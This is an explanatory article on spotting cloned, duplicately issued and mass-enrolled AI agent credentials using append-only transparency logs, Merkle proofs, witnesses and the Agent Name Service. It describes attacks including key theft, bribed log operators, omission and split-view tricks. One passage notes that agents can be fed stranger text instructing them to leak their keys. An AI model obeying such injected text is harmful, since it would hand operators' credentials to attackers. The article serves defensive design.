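# Detecting cloned and mass-enrolled AI agent identities with verifiable logs

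## What a clone and a mass-enrolled agent are

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and then takes that step by calling other software, such as a payment system or another company's agent. The service it calls needs to know whose agent is calling, so the agent presents a credential, a piece of data that proves its identity, and the service checks it before doing business.

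A credential can mislead a service even when it passes every check. A thief may have copied it. The issuer, the party that grants credentials, may have granted it for a name that already had an owner. Or one operator may have collected hundreds of valid credentials to pose as hundreds of unrelated agents. The web's certificate system already uses one remedy, a transparency log, which is a public record that accepts new entries but does not let anyone remove or change an old one unnoticed. Programs called monitors read the log and flag entries that look unauthorised. How much a monitor can find depends heavily on which of the three has happened.

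### Keys, certificates and tokens

Most strong credentials rest on a key pair, two long numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. An agent can use the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A service can test a caller by sending it a fresh random number and asking for a signature over it. A valid signature proves that the caller has the private key at that moment, but doesn't show whether anyone else has it too.

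A public key is only a number, so a certificate ties it to a name. The certificate contains the name, the key and an expiry date, and is signed by an issuer such as a certificate authority. The service that checks the certificate and acts on the result is called the relying party. When a purchasing agent connects to a supplier, the supplier's server checks the issuer's signature with the issuer's public key, which it already has. It then checks the expiry date and asks the agent to sign fresh data. If these checks succeed, the server treats the caller as the agent named in the certificate.

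An agent's name alone can't prove its identity, because anyone can type it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also separates an agent's identifier from its credential, and requires a cryptographic link between the two. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its authors work at companies that include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, and an IETF working group had adopted it by September 2026.

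Many agents use a weaker credential called a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. The most common long-lived kind is the API key, which a software service gives its customers so their programs can connect. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they have no cryptographic binding, convey no identity and are hard to replace. API keys are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right.

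A proof-of-possession token is a better design because it works only with a fresh signature from a particular private key. Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it unless they also take the private key, in which case they can use it as freely as the owner.

### One purchasing agent, fifty copies

Suppose a supermarket chain runs fifty copies of a purchasing agent under the name purchasing.grocer.example, each negotiating with a different supplier. The chain is the operator, and each running copy is an instance, with its own conversation and its own unfinished task. All fifty share the name, but they need not share a key. The chain can put one private key in all fifty copies, give each copy its own key under the shared name, or give each copy its own key and its own name. All three arrangements are legitimate, and they look quite different from outside.

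In current practice, agent instances tend to share an identity. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, describes how this works in OAuth, the standard for giving one piece of software limited access to another. An agent platform registers a single client identifier and runs all its instances under it, so the services they call receive the same identity for every instance. To block one faulty instance, a service must block them all. McGuinness proposes that the platform give each instance its own identifier, and forbids deriving that identifier from a key, because an instance that changes its key is still the same instance.

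Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, says agents share credentials because the employee who creates an agent usually lacks the authority to set up credentials at the services the agent will call. One credential therefore serves the whole installation, and the services can't tell which agent did what. (Carleton works at Anthropic, but the proposal is an early personal draft.) Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from an IETF meeting in San Francisco that the field has been imprecise about whether an identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it.

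### Three different problems

A credential is cloned when more than one party holds its private key or token and at least one of them is unauthorised. For example, an attacker breaks into one of the supermarket's servers, copies the private key and starts a fifty-first purchasing agent somewhere else. The issuer correctly granted one certificate to the right company and took no part in the attack. The chain's own fifty copies are not clones in this sense, even if they all share a key, because the chain authorised every one of them.

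Duplicate issuance occurs when an issuer grants a second credential for a name that already has one, without the name owner's consent. The attacker generates a new key pair instead of stealing the supermarket's key, then deceives, bribes or hacks an issuer into certifying it under purchasing.grocer.example. Two sets of certificates then exist for one name, and a supplier's server will accept either. If the supermarket chain itself requests fifty certificates under one name, that is not duplicate issuance, because the chain has consented.

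In mass enrolment, or a Sybil attack, one operator obtains many valid identities that pass for independent agents. The operator steals nothing and borrows no one's name. For example, a dishonest supplier might register three hundred buying agents, each with its own name and key, to bid up a price or praise its own goods. Each certificate is correct, but the supplier creates the false impression that three hundred parties are taking part. A supermarket that gives fifty copies of its agent separate names does not deceive its suppliers in this way if they know that all fifty buy for the same chain.

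The literature does not always distinguish clones from mass-enrolled agents. Otsuka and colleagues use the term "Sybil attack" for a single agent identity that runs on hundreds of instances, all with the same credential, to inflate a vote or a reputation score. Under the definitions here, that is a shared or cloned credential. The difference matters because a voting system that counts distinct credentials would reduce those hundreds of instances to one vote, but would count the dishonest supplier's agents as three hundred.

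### Why enrolling many identities is hard to prevent

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is the classic treatment of mass enrolment. It studies peer-to-peer systems, which are networks of computers that share work without a central server. Such systems protect a file by storing it on several machines, so that no single dishonest machine can destroy it. This protection fails if those machines are actually one machine using several names. Douceur therefore distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, the label by which others know it. A fingerprint of a public key makes a good identity because nobody else can forge it, but a participant can create as many identities as it likes by generating more key pairs.

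Douceur argues that without a trusted authority, two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard computational puzzles within a time limit. Four short proofs show that such tests achieve little.

A system can try to limit mass enrollment by requiring each identity to solve a computational puzzle, but this defense has two limits. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can present ρ identities. A system that admits an ordinary laptop will therefore admit four hundred identities from someone with the power of four hundred laptops. Second, the system has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzle for one identity after another on the same machine, without limit.

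The other two proofs deal with vouching, where a system admits a newcomer once *q* existing members have accepted it. Any *q* colluding members can vouch for any number of invented newcomers, and a smaller group can do the same if it has enough computing power to pass as *q* members. If the honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest permissible machine can present about |C|/*q* identities, where |C| is the number of honest members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, the attacker can divide them into a hundred groups of ten and present a different identity to each group in turn, gaining a hundred accepted identities with one machine. A system built to tolerate a third of its identities being hostile could then tolerate only one hostile participant in three hundred.

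Douceur concludes that without a central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions that no large system can meet. The authority must vouch for a one-to-one match between participants and identities. An ordinary certificate authority vouches only that a key belongs with a name, so it can issue three hundred accurate certificates to one customer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur offers no method for enforcing one identity each. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive at scale, and the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities. Logging certificates does not ensure one identity per participant if the issuer never checked for it.

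### Why agents make it worse

Private keys on ordinary servers can also be copied, and people have run fake accounts for decades. With agents, there is much more legitimate copying alongside the fraudulent kind. A person has one body that a passport officer can inspect, and a company's web server usually stays in place for years under a known operator, but agent platforms create and retire agents as the work requires, such as one for a chat channel and another for a code repository. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities at large companies that found 144 of them for every human identity. They also point out that a copied software package, model or API key is cryptographically indistinguishable from the original.

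*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates one agent from another as actors with goals of their own. In its running example, an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and the paper finds no obvious answer to whether that makes one agent or eighteen. A copy may also include only the model, the model and its instructions, or the entire conversation so far. The paper says that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a false company. That figure is rhetorical, not measured, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier. Mass enrolment is a failure of thin identity, in which nobody can connect, for example, three hundred agents to the one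 person behind them.

Their remedy avoids having to count agents. Each group of agents would act through a registered legal entity with a human owner and a master key. The agent in charge would issue each instance a limited token, such as one that allows purchases up to $100 or one that only allows viewing settings. A bank would check the token without having to decide what counts as one agent. This works well for telling authorised copies apart, but badly once somebody steals a key. Whatever an agent does with the entity's credential counts as the entity's own act, so the owner would be responsible for a thief's purchases until someone discovered the copy.

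Memory is no better than software at distinguishing an agent from its clone. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built a system that keeps an agent's identity, memory and code separate from the machine and model that run it. They moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced its OpenAI model with one from Anthropic. The agent kept its identity, its memory and its 22 past task numbers. It moved to the desktop as a bundle of 76 files, and anyone who copied such a bundle to two servers would have two agents with the same identifier and memories.

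Zhao and Zhao argue that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. Their software keeps a counter that rises whenever the agent moves, and a copy with an old number must refuse to work. In their main series of tests, all fourteen left-behind copies refused, but those copies were running the cooperative software. Zhao and Zhao state that a hostile copy with working credentials falls outside the scheme, and they did not test one. A supplier that checks only a certificate and a signature cannot tell the stolen agent from the rightful one. Stopping a hostile copy requires the services themselves to reject it, somebody to revoke the credential, or an outside authority to decide which copy is legitimate.

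Agents can also lose keys in an unusual way, because they read text from strangers that may contain instructions to reveal secrets. Kasselman and colleagues therefore forbid giving the language model any access to the agent's credentials, which the surrounding program should handle instead.

### What each problem leaves on record

Even a complete public list of the certificates issued to agents, with cryptographic proofs that no entry has been deleted, would not reveal that a key was stolen after its certificate was issued. The list records only issuance, so a later theft adds no entry and can be detected only through evidence from the key's use. Many issuers publish no such list.

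Duplicate issuance adds an entry to the list, but it may not stand out. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which limit the damage from theft but also increase the number of entries. If the supermarket gives each of its fifty copies a key and a new certificate every day, the list gains 350 legitimate entries a week under one name, and the attacker's certificate would be the 351st. The supermarket can recognise it by comparing the list with its own records, which a stranger doesn't have.

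| Problem | What happened | What the record of issuance contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate issuance | An issuer certified a second key under an existing name without the owner's consent | An extra entry under that name, which the owner can recognise as foreign |
| Mass enrolment | One operator obtained many names and keys | Many entries, each valid on its own; any clue lies in what they have in common |
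| Cloned credential | Someone copied a private key or token after issuance | Nothing new; the only entry is the original, correct one |

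## How an append-only log proves what it contains

The web's transparency logs are part of Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers began designing after a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority.

In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar's systems and issued certificates for other people's websites. In August somebody used one of them to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Browsers accepted it because they trusted several hundred authorities, any of which could vouch for any site. Laurie, in *Certificate Transparency*, reports at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Nobody may ever know the full count, because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. By 20 September the company was bankrupt. The Dutch government had also relied on DigiNotar, so when it lost its trusted status, people in the Netherlands could not trade cars or clear customs electronically.

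According to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs its own logs, Google caught the fraud through certificate pinning, in which a browser carries a fixed list of acceptable certificates for particular sites. Pinning suits a few large sites but scales badly. A site that loses its key stays unreachable until its pin expires.

In November 2011, *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) proposed a more general scheme to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for an authority to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain owner's knowledge. This is a weaker aim than preventing the certificate. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), which turned the proposal into a protocol, states that "the logs do not themselves prevent misissue". Under this scheme, DigiNotar's attacker could still have obtained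 certificates, but browsers would have refused any that no log had accepted, and the owners of the affected sites could have found the logged ones by reading the logs.

Enforcement took years. *Our Story*, Certificate Transparency's own history, dates Chrome's logging requirement for all new certificates to 2018 and Apple's to later that year. In 2017, the logs had exposed thousands of certificates wrongly issued by Symantec, a large American authority, and all the major platforms eventually stopped trusting Symantec.

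### A tree over eight registrations

The logs rely on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint called a hash. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, whose hashes are always 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Suppose a registry of agents keeps a log with eight entries, and the sixth is the supermarket's purchasing.grocer.example. The registry hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h5 and h6 produce h56. It keeps joining and hashing the results in the same way until one hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.

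```
                    root
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
     / \       / \        / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Every hash depends on everything below it, so a change to any entry changes the root. The registry signs a statement of the log's size and root, called a checkpoint. Before hashing, the registry puts a 0x00 byte in front of each entry and a 0x01 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, an attacker could pass off the 64 bytes of h5 and h6 as an entry.

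To prove that the purchasing agent is in the log, the registry sends the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. A supplier that has the agent's entry and a checkpoint can check this alone. It hashes the entry to get h6, combines h5 with h6 to get h56, combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root equals the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the tree. A registry that had left the entry out would have to find other values that lead from h6 to the signed root, which would require breaking SHA-256.

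A consistency proof shows that the registry has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Say the supermarket saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of h1234 and h56. Two more agents then register, and the supermarket asks for proof that the first six entries are still there. The registry sends h1234, h56 and h78. The supermarket hashes h1234 with h56 and compares the result with the old root. It then hashes h56 with h78, hashes h1234 with that result, and compares the final hash with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both trees, because h1234 and h56 went into both calculations.

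If the registry had deleted the third entry in the meantime, h1234 would be different, and no single value would produce both the old root and the new one. Consistency proofs sometimes need an extra hash. Going from three entries to eight takes four (h3, h4, h12 and h5678), because the third entry had no neighbour to pair with when the log had only three entries.

These proofs stay small because each extra level of the tree doubles its capacity but adds only one hash. For a log of *n* entries, an inclusion proof needs about log₂ *n* hashes, and a consistency proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1. An inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Cloudflare counts over 17 billion certificates logged since 2013, and a single tree of that size would need about 34 hashes.

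Proving that something is absent is much harder. The supermarket may want to know that no second entry exists for purchasing.grocer.example, but the log lists entries in order of arrival, so a rogue one could be anywhere. Hicks (2023) notes in *SoK*, a survey of transparency systems, that the proof needed to look up a particular certificate grows in proportion to the log's size. A tree sorted by name makes lookup proofs short but requires long proofs that nothing has disappeared.

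*Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) proposes keeping the log in order of arrival while the operator also builds a small sorted tree over each new batch of certificates. The entries on either side of where a name would appear then prove that the batch does not contain it. A name owner would receive about 24 Kb of proofs a day from each log and would no longer have to trust the service that sends them. At least one honest monitor must still check that the operator built each sorted tree correctly.

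### A promise in place of a proof

Ideally, every certificate would arrive with its inclusion proof attached, but Laurie explains that Google gave up that plan because certificate authorities refused to wait hours or days before issuing. A log that must stay available runs on machines in several places, which have to agree on the order of entries before the operator can sign a new root. This is usually quick, but a network failure could delay it that long.

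The certificate authority first submits a pre-certificate, which has the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log operator checks that the chain of signatures leads back to an authority it recognises, which keeps out spam and shows who is to blame for a bad entry. The operator then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, typically up to 24 hours. The authority puts this timestamp into the final certificate. A browser checks the operator's signature on the timestamp but does not check the log's tree.

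During that delay, someone can use a fraudulent certificate and monitors will not find it in the log. A day is short compared with the months a web certificate lasts, but agents may use much shorter-lived credentials. A one-hour credential could expire 23 hours before its entry has to appear, so the log could help establish what happened but could not warn anyone in time.

### Omission and split views

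A dishonest operator could break the promise. Suppose an attacker bribes both an issuer and a log operator. The issuer certifies the attacker's key under purchasing.grocer.example, and the operator signs a timestamp but never adds the certificate to the tree. Suppliers accept the certificate because the timestamp is valid, while the supermarket reads the whole log and finds nothing wrong. A supplier could expose this omission attack by asking for an inclusion proof after the merge delay. The operator could not produce one, and the signed timestamp would show that it had promised to add the certificate.

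In a split view, the operator keeps two trees. It shows suppliers the one that contains the rogue certificate and the supermarket the one that does not. Every proof succeeds because each tree is a valid append-only log. The fraud can be detected only when someone who has seen one tree compares checkpoints with someone who has seen the other. Two signed checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect are conclusive evidence against the operator.

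Split views have occurred in practice, though the known case was an accident. In 2016 the Spanish certificate authority Izenpe, which also ran a log, reused the log's signing key for testing and so produced two versions of the log. According to *Our Story*, Izenpe lost its place as a log operator as a result.

Google audits timestamps to detect certificates that logs have omitted. Chrome users who opt in upload a random sample of the certificates and timestamps they encounter, and a Google monitor checks that each certificate reached its log. The users give up some privacy, because the certificates show which sites they visited. A browser could ask the log for proof directly, but that would reveal the same information to the log operator.

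In gossip, readers of a log exchange checkpoints and compare them to detect split views. Laurie suggested attaching a few checkpoints to ordinary connections between browsers and websites. This would add little overhead, because anyone with two consistent checkpoints from one log can discard the older one. Forged checkpoints would not spread, because every reader can check the operator's signature. Gossip never came into general use, partly because browsers have no standard way to contact one another and many are behind home routers.

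Witnesses are a few named parties that replace this loose exchange. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it saw from a log, requires a consistency proof for the next one, and countersigns only if the proof succeeds. Suppose a log has ten witnesses and suppliers accept only checkpoints with seven countersignatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need fourteen signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Witnesses do not judge the entries, and they cannot detect a certificate that was never added to the log.

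An operator can also anchor its checkpoints by publishing them where everyone sees the same copy, such as on a public bulletin board or a blockchain. This works only if readers compare the checkpoint they received with the published one. It also requires relying on another system. Laurie objected in 2014 that basing web identity on Bitcoin would waste energy and introduce new trusted parties.

### What a formal analysis found

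Until recently it was unclear exactly whom a user still has to trust with all these mechanisms in place. Treitz and Künnemann (2026) worked this out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* using Tamarin, a program that either proves that a protocol has a given property or finds an attack on it. Their September 2026 model allows any number of issuers, log operators, monitors and browsers. The attacker controls the network and can corrupt participants but cannot break the cryptography. A corrupt operator can therefore keep as many versions of its log as it likes, but it cannot forge a proof about any of them.

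Treitz and Künnemann test for accountability. If a browser accepts a certificate whose contents no honest issuer has checked, the evidence must identify every responsible party and no innocent ones. To make issuers accountable, each root authority must list in a public database the intermediate authorities that issue certificates on its behalf. An intermediate that signs a rogue certificate is to blame if it is on the list; otherwise, the root authority that secretly certified it is to blame.

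Without logs, this standard can be met only if somebody checks certificates independently, for instance by telephoning the website's owner. Plain Certificate Transparency meets it only if both the monitor and the logs are honest. Tamarin found the omission attack, in which a corrupt log hides the entry from an honest monitor and nobody is blamed. Even with honest logs, a certificate is guaranteed to be visible only after the merge delay.

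Auditing timestamps works even if the log is dishonest, because the auditor receives the certificate, signed by its issuer. The signature is evidence against the issuer if the certificate is fraudulent, and the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator if the certificate is missing from the log.

Gossip does not remove the need for an honest log. It exposes an operator that shows different trees to different people, but a checkpoint contains no issuer's signature, so the monitor cannot tell which certificate was involved or whether any certificate was fraudulent. An operator acting alone can create this uncertainty by proving to a browser that a legitimate certificate is in the log and then showing the monitor a tree without it.

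| Arrangement | Who must be honest for a rogue certificate to be traced to its issuer | Can an honest monitor expose a cheating log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates without logs | An outside party that checks certificates independently | Not applicable |
| Plain Certificate Transparency | Monitor and logs | No |
| Gossip between readers | Monitor and logs | Yes |
| Timestamp auditing | Monitor | Yes |

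Auditing gives a guarantee only for the certificates that somebody audits. If browsers audit each certificate with probability *p* and an attacker shows rogue certificates to *n* of them, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attack on 500 people would have a more than 99% chance of detection. An attack on a single target, such as impersonating an agent to one chosen supplier, would have a 1% chance.

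Treitz and Künnemann also examined the policies and tested the behavior of five browsers. All five require logging, but the researchers found none that checks for itself whether a certificate is in a log.

| Browser | Audits timestamps | Timestamps required | Trusted log operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A random sample, for users who opt in | 2 | 7 |
| Firefox | No | 2 | 7 |
| Safari | No | 2 | 8 |
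| Brave | No information | 2 | 7 or 8 |
| Edge | No information | No information | No information |

Certificates valid for more than 180 days need a third timestamp. Two timestamps from separate operators protect against one corrupt log, but an attacker who controls an issuer can choose which two operators to corrupt. With seven trusted operators, the system is safe only if at least six refuse to collude. The browsers' lists of trusted logs are nearly identical, and websites have no reason to use a log that Chrome does not accept. Treitz and Künnemann conclude that Google in effect decides which logs everyone trusts, and Google runs some of those logs.

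With auditing, everyone still has to trust the monitor. If it does nothing about a rogue certificate, nobody else can tell whether it ignored the certificate or never saw it. Treitz and Künnemann added receipts to their model to close this gap. A receipt is the monitor's signed statement that it has seen a particular version of the log, and the browser requires this receipt before continuing. If the owner of the name later finds the rogue certificate in use, the receipt shows that the monitor stayed silent. With receipts, the analysis can assign blame correctly even when issuers, logs and monitors may all be corrupt. Treitz and Künnemann present this only as a proof of concept and have not worked out a deployable design.

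Their proofs concern the protocol, so faulty software could still break the guarantees. The model also leaves out revocation and assumes the monitor knows which certificates are genuine. That assumption is reasonable for a company that records its own requests, such as the supermarket.

### Detecting split views without a noticeboard

Public noticeboards, blockchains and gossip networks all depend on something outside the log. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, October 2026) instead uses the contacts that users already have, such as the address books in an encrypted messaging service. The server publishes a statement in each period, such as a log's root. Fortress guarantees that either all users end up with the same statement, or at least one honest user obtains proof of the server's misbehaviour that anyone can verify.

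Users can check the server by signing the statement they received and forwarding it to their contacts. These messages travel through the same server, but it cannot forge the signatures. The method fails when someone loses a phone and needs a new key, because the server can then distribute a false key in that person's name and cut them off from everyone else. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that no protocol can prevent this unless the user has at least one contact outside the server's control for each reset.

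In Fortress, a user who resets a key meets one contact in person, perhaps to scan a code on a phone, and gets the current statement and the contacts' keys from them. The other contacts don't accept the new key based on that contact's report alone, because a single compromised contact could then spread false keys through the whole network. Each of them waits until a majority of the user's other contacts have reported the same key. Since a person's contacts often don't know one another, Fortress also gives each user the keys of their contacts' contacts. The reports need no extra signatures because the server commits to its whole list of keys in one short digest, and a user who signs that digest vouches for every key they have checked against it.

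This guarantee holds as long as the server has not compromised users who are too close together in the network. The proof also assumes that all users are always online and move through the periods in sync, and Kucherenko and colleagues say that the protocol is not ready to deploy. Agents that trade with one another also form a network of contacts, but a riskier one, because people mostly choose whom to put in an address book, whereas an agent may deal with any stranger that presents a valid certificate. An operator with three hundred enrolled identities could use them to make up most of such an agent's contacts and vouch for any key it chose.

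### Certificates that contain their own proof

The logs in use on the web follow the 2013 protocol. The IETF later published a revision, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, but Treitz and Künnemann know of no implementation of it. A larger change is now under way, prompted by the size of signatures that can withstand a quantum computer.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft with authors from companies including Google, Apple and Cloudflare, reports that a signature today can be as small as 64 bytes, while the smallest version of the leading post-quantum scheme needs 2,420. With that scheme, two signed timestamps and the issuer's own signature would add 7,260 bytes to every new connection. Logs would also have to store larger keys and signatures in each entry, and shorter certificate lifetimes increase the number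 of entries.

Today an issuer signs a certificate and then sends it to logs that others run. Under the draft, the issuer first adds the entry to its own log and signs the log's new state. It then submits the log to cosigners, independent parties that check its operation, much as witnesses do, and add their signatures. Some cosigners also keep full copies of the log. The certificate consists of the entry's details, an inclusion proof and these signatures. One issuer signature can cover a large batch of certificates, and each entry stores a hash of the public key instead of the key itself.

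An up-to-date browser can skip the signatures. It receives certain roots (the draft calls them landmarks) in advance and then needs only a certificate's inclusion proof against one of them. For a landmark that covers a million certificates, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

The design also removes the weakness that omission attacks exploit, because each certificate comes with proof that it is in the log rather than a promise to add it. Google (2026) goes further and says that nobody can issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. The certificate must be in a tree, but whether that tree is public depends on the cosigners. An issuer that colluded with every cosigner a browser requires could keep a second tree and show it only to its victims. Browsers' choice of required cosigners will therefore matter as much as the mathematics.

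In December 2026 these certificates were still being tested. *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome* (Ahmed) describes a live test by Google and Cloudflare with about 1,000 of them, each backed by an ordinary certificate in case something failed. Google plans a separate list of trusted issuers for them in 2027. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, aimed to have a test service by the end of 2026 and be ready for production in 2027 (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*, 2026).

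Cloudflare is setting up a certificate authority to issue post-quantum website certificates and has applied to four programmes that decide which issuers browsers and operating systems trust (Zorz, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, 2026). It aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March 2027 (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026). Post-quantum methods already protect the encryption keys in 73% of the connections that people make to Cloudflare's network, but the certificates that identify the websites are not yet post-quantum.

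## Logs that record agent identities

Browsers reject web certificates that no public log has accepted, so issuers log their certificates. Nobody enforces a similar rule for AI agents. The web's logs also accept only certificates from authorities they recognise, and many agents get theirs from private authorities. Some designers of agent identity systems have therefore built separate logs.

The main example is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which names each agent after an internet domain. GoDaddy, the world's largest seller of domain names, runs it as a public service. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, a draft for the IETF by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), describes the design. They work at GoDaddy, Cisco, DistributedApps.ai and the software security nonprofit OWASP.

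### Registering one agent

Suppose the supermarket registers version 2.0.0 of its purchasing agent. The supermarket generates a key pair for each of two certificates and keeps both private keys. It then sends a registry the agent's domain name, version number and network address, with a certificate request for each public key. It can also include its Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that identifies a company.

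The registry first checks that the supermarket controls the domain by giving it a random value to publish, either on a website at that domain or in the domain's DNS records, which are its entries in the internet's public directory of names. Web certificate authorities use the same automated procedure, called ACME.

Next, the registry obtains the two certificates. The server certificate comes from a public authority, covers purchasing.grocer.example and stays in place when the agent's software changes. The identity certificate covers the domain and the version together. A private authority issues it because the rules for public web certificates forbid the kind of name that ANS uses, so a supplier must install the private authority's root certificate before it can check the agent's identity.

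The registry then signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log, a step that Courtney and colleagues call the "point of no return". The log operator checks the registry's signature, adds the entry and signs a new checkpoint. The draft's target for this is a median of under half a second, so the registry can wait for it and doesn't need the promise of later inclusion that web logs give.

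Finally, the registry delivers the certificates and a list of DNS records for the supermarket to publish. One record contains the server certificate's fingerprint, and another, the badge record, gives the address of the agent's log entry.

Under this order of steps, nobody receives an identity certificate before the log contains its entry. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes a different order for the live service, in which the applicant receives the certificates, then the DNS records go up, and then the log entry appears. If the service works as documented, an applicant who stopped before the last step would have valid certificates that the log does not list.

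Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number, a new identity certificate and a new registration. The old version stays active until the supermarket retires it. To undo a bad release, the supermarket registers the old code again under a higher number. So a company that updates its agent weekly would add 52 legitimate registrations a year under one domain.

### What the log records

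Courtney and colleagues give a sample entry for a customer support agent.

| Part of the entry | Content in the sample |
|---|---|
| Event | Registration of version 1.5.0 at support.example.com |
| Operator | A provider number assigned by the registry, and a Legal Entity Identifier |
| Certificates | The fingerprint of each of the two certificates |
| Domain check | The method used, and whether the domain signs its DNS records |
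| DNS records | The records that point to the agent and to its log entry |
| Registry | The particular registry server that handled the request |
| Dates | Issued 5 March 2026, expires 5 October 2026 |

An owner can compare these fingerprints with those of its own certificates. A fingerprint is a hash of the whole certificate and does not reveal the public key inside it, so a reader cannot tell from the entries alone whether two agents share a key.

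The registry logs an agent's registration, renewal, deprecation (a notice that users should move to another version), revocation and expiry. It does not log applications that fail or that the applicant cancels before activation. If someone tried to register the supermarket's domain and failed the domain check ten times, the attempts would not appear in the public record.

No field in the log entry identifies a running copy, so the entry would look the same whether the supermarket ran one purchasing agent or fifty under that registration.

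### Bronze, Silver and Gold

A client that is about to connect to a registered agent can run up to three checks.

| Level | What the client checks |
|---|---|
| Bronze | A public authority issued the server certificate, and it is valid |
| Silver | Bronze, and the certificate's fingerprint matches the one in the domain's DNS records |
| Gold | Silver, and the log contains a registration with the same fingerprint |

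The level describes what a client has checked, so two clients can reach different levels with the same agent.

If an attacker tricks a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for a supplier's domain, the attacker's server passes at Bronze but fails at Silver, because the supplier's DNS records contain a different fingerprint. If the attacker can also change the DNS records, the server passes at Silver but fails at Gold, unless the attacker has also registered their own certificate. A thief with the supplier's private key passes at all three levels, because the certificate is genuine.

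A lookalike domain can also reach Gold. Courtney and colleagues introduce ANS with the example of a payment agent that must decide whether to wire $50,000 to an invoicing agent, which may be running on a domain that merely resembles the supplier's. The owner of the lookalike domain can legitimately pass the domain check and register. The payment agent can tell the two domains apart only by the optional company identifier or by already knowing the supplier's domain.

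The upper levels are also not always available. Silver works only if the domain signs its DNS records with DNSSEC. If it does not, the registry issues a warning but accepts the registration, and clients must ignore the fingerprint in DNS. A client that can't reach the log falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker who can block the client's access to the log can therefore remove the third check, unless the client already has proof of the log entry.

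When a registered purchasing agent calls a supplier's registered agent, the supplier's server checks the caller's identity certificate against the private authority, and the purchasing agent looks up the supplier's server in the log. The connection procedure in the draft does not include a step where the supplier looks up the purchasing agent in the log. The supplier could do this, because the identity certificate gives the domain and version needed to find the badge record. Without this lookup, the supplier relies entirely on the private authority.

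### Receipts

An agent can also carry proof of its registration. For this, ANS uses receipts in the style of SCITT, an architecture for logging signed statements about software and other products. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard published in June, defines SCITT. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a log operator, who adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt.

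The receipt includes an inclusion proof. The supermarket can attach the receipt to its agent's Trust Card, an optional signed description of the agent that the supermarket publishes on its domain. A supplier with the log's public key can then check the registration without contacting the log.

A receipt proves that an event entered the log, but an agent can still show it after losing its registration. GoDaddy's *ans* (2026), an open-source version of the registry and log, therefore adds status tokens, signed statements of an agent's current status that expire after one hour. A supplier that relies on a token could still accept a revoked agent for up to an hour.

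### When someone else registers the same domain

Domains change hands, so an ANS registry must be able to transfer a name to a new owner. The registry repeats the domain check at each renewal and each new version, and a monitoring service watches the domain's official ownership data for changes. The registry also compares provider numbers when it receives an application. If a different provider proves control of a domain that already has an active registration, the registry must revoke the earlier registration and log the revocation.

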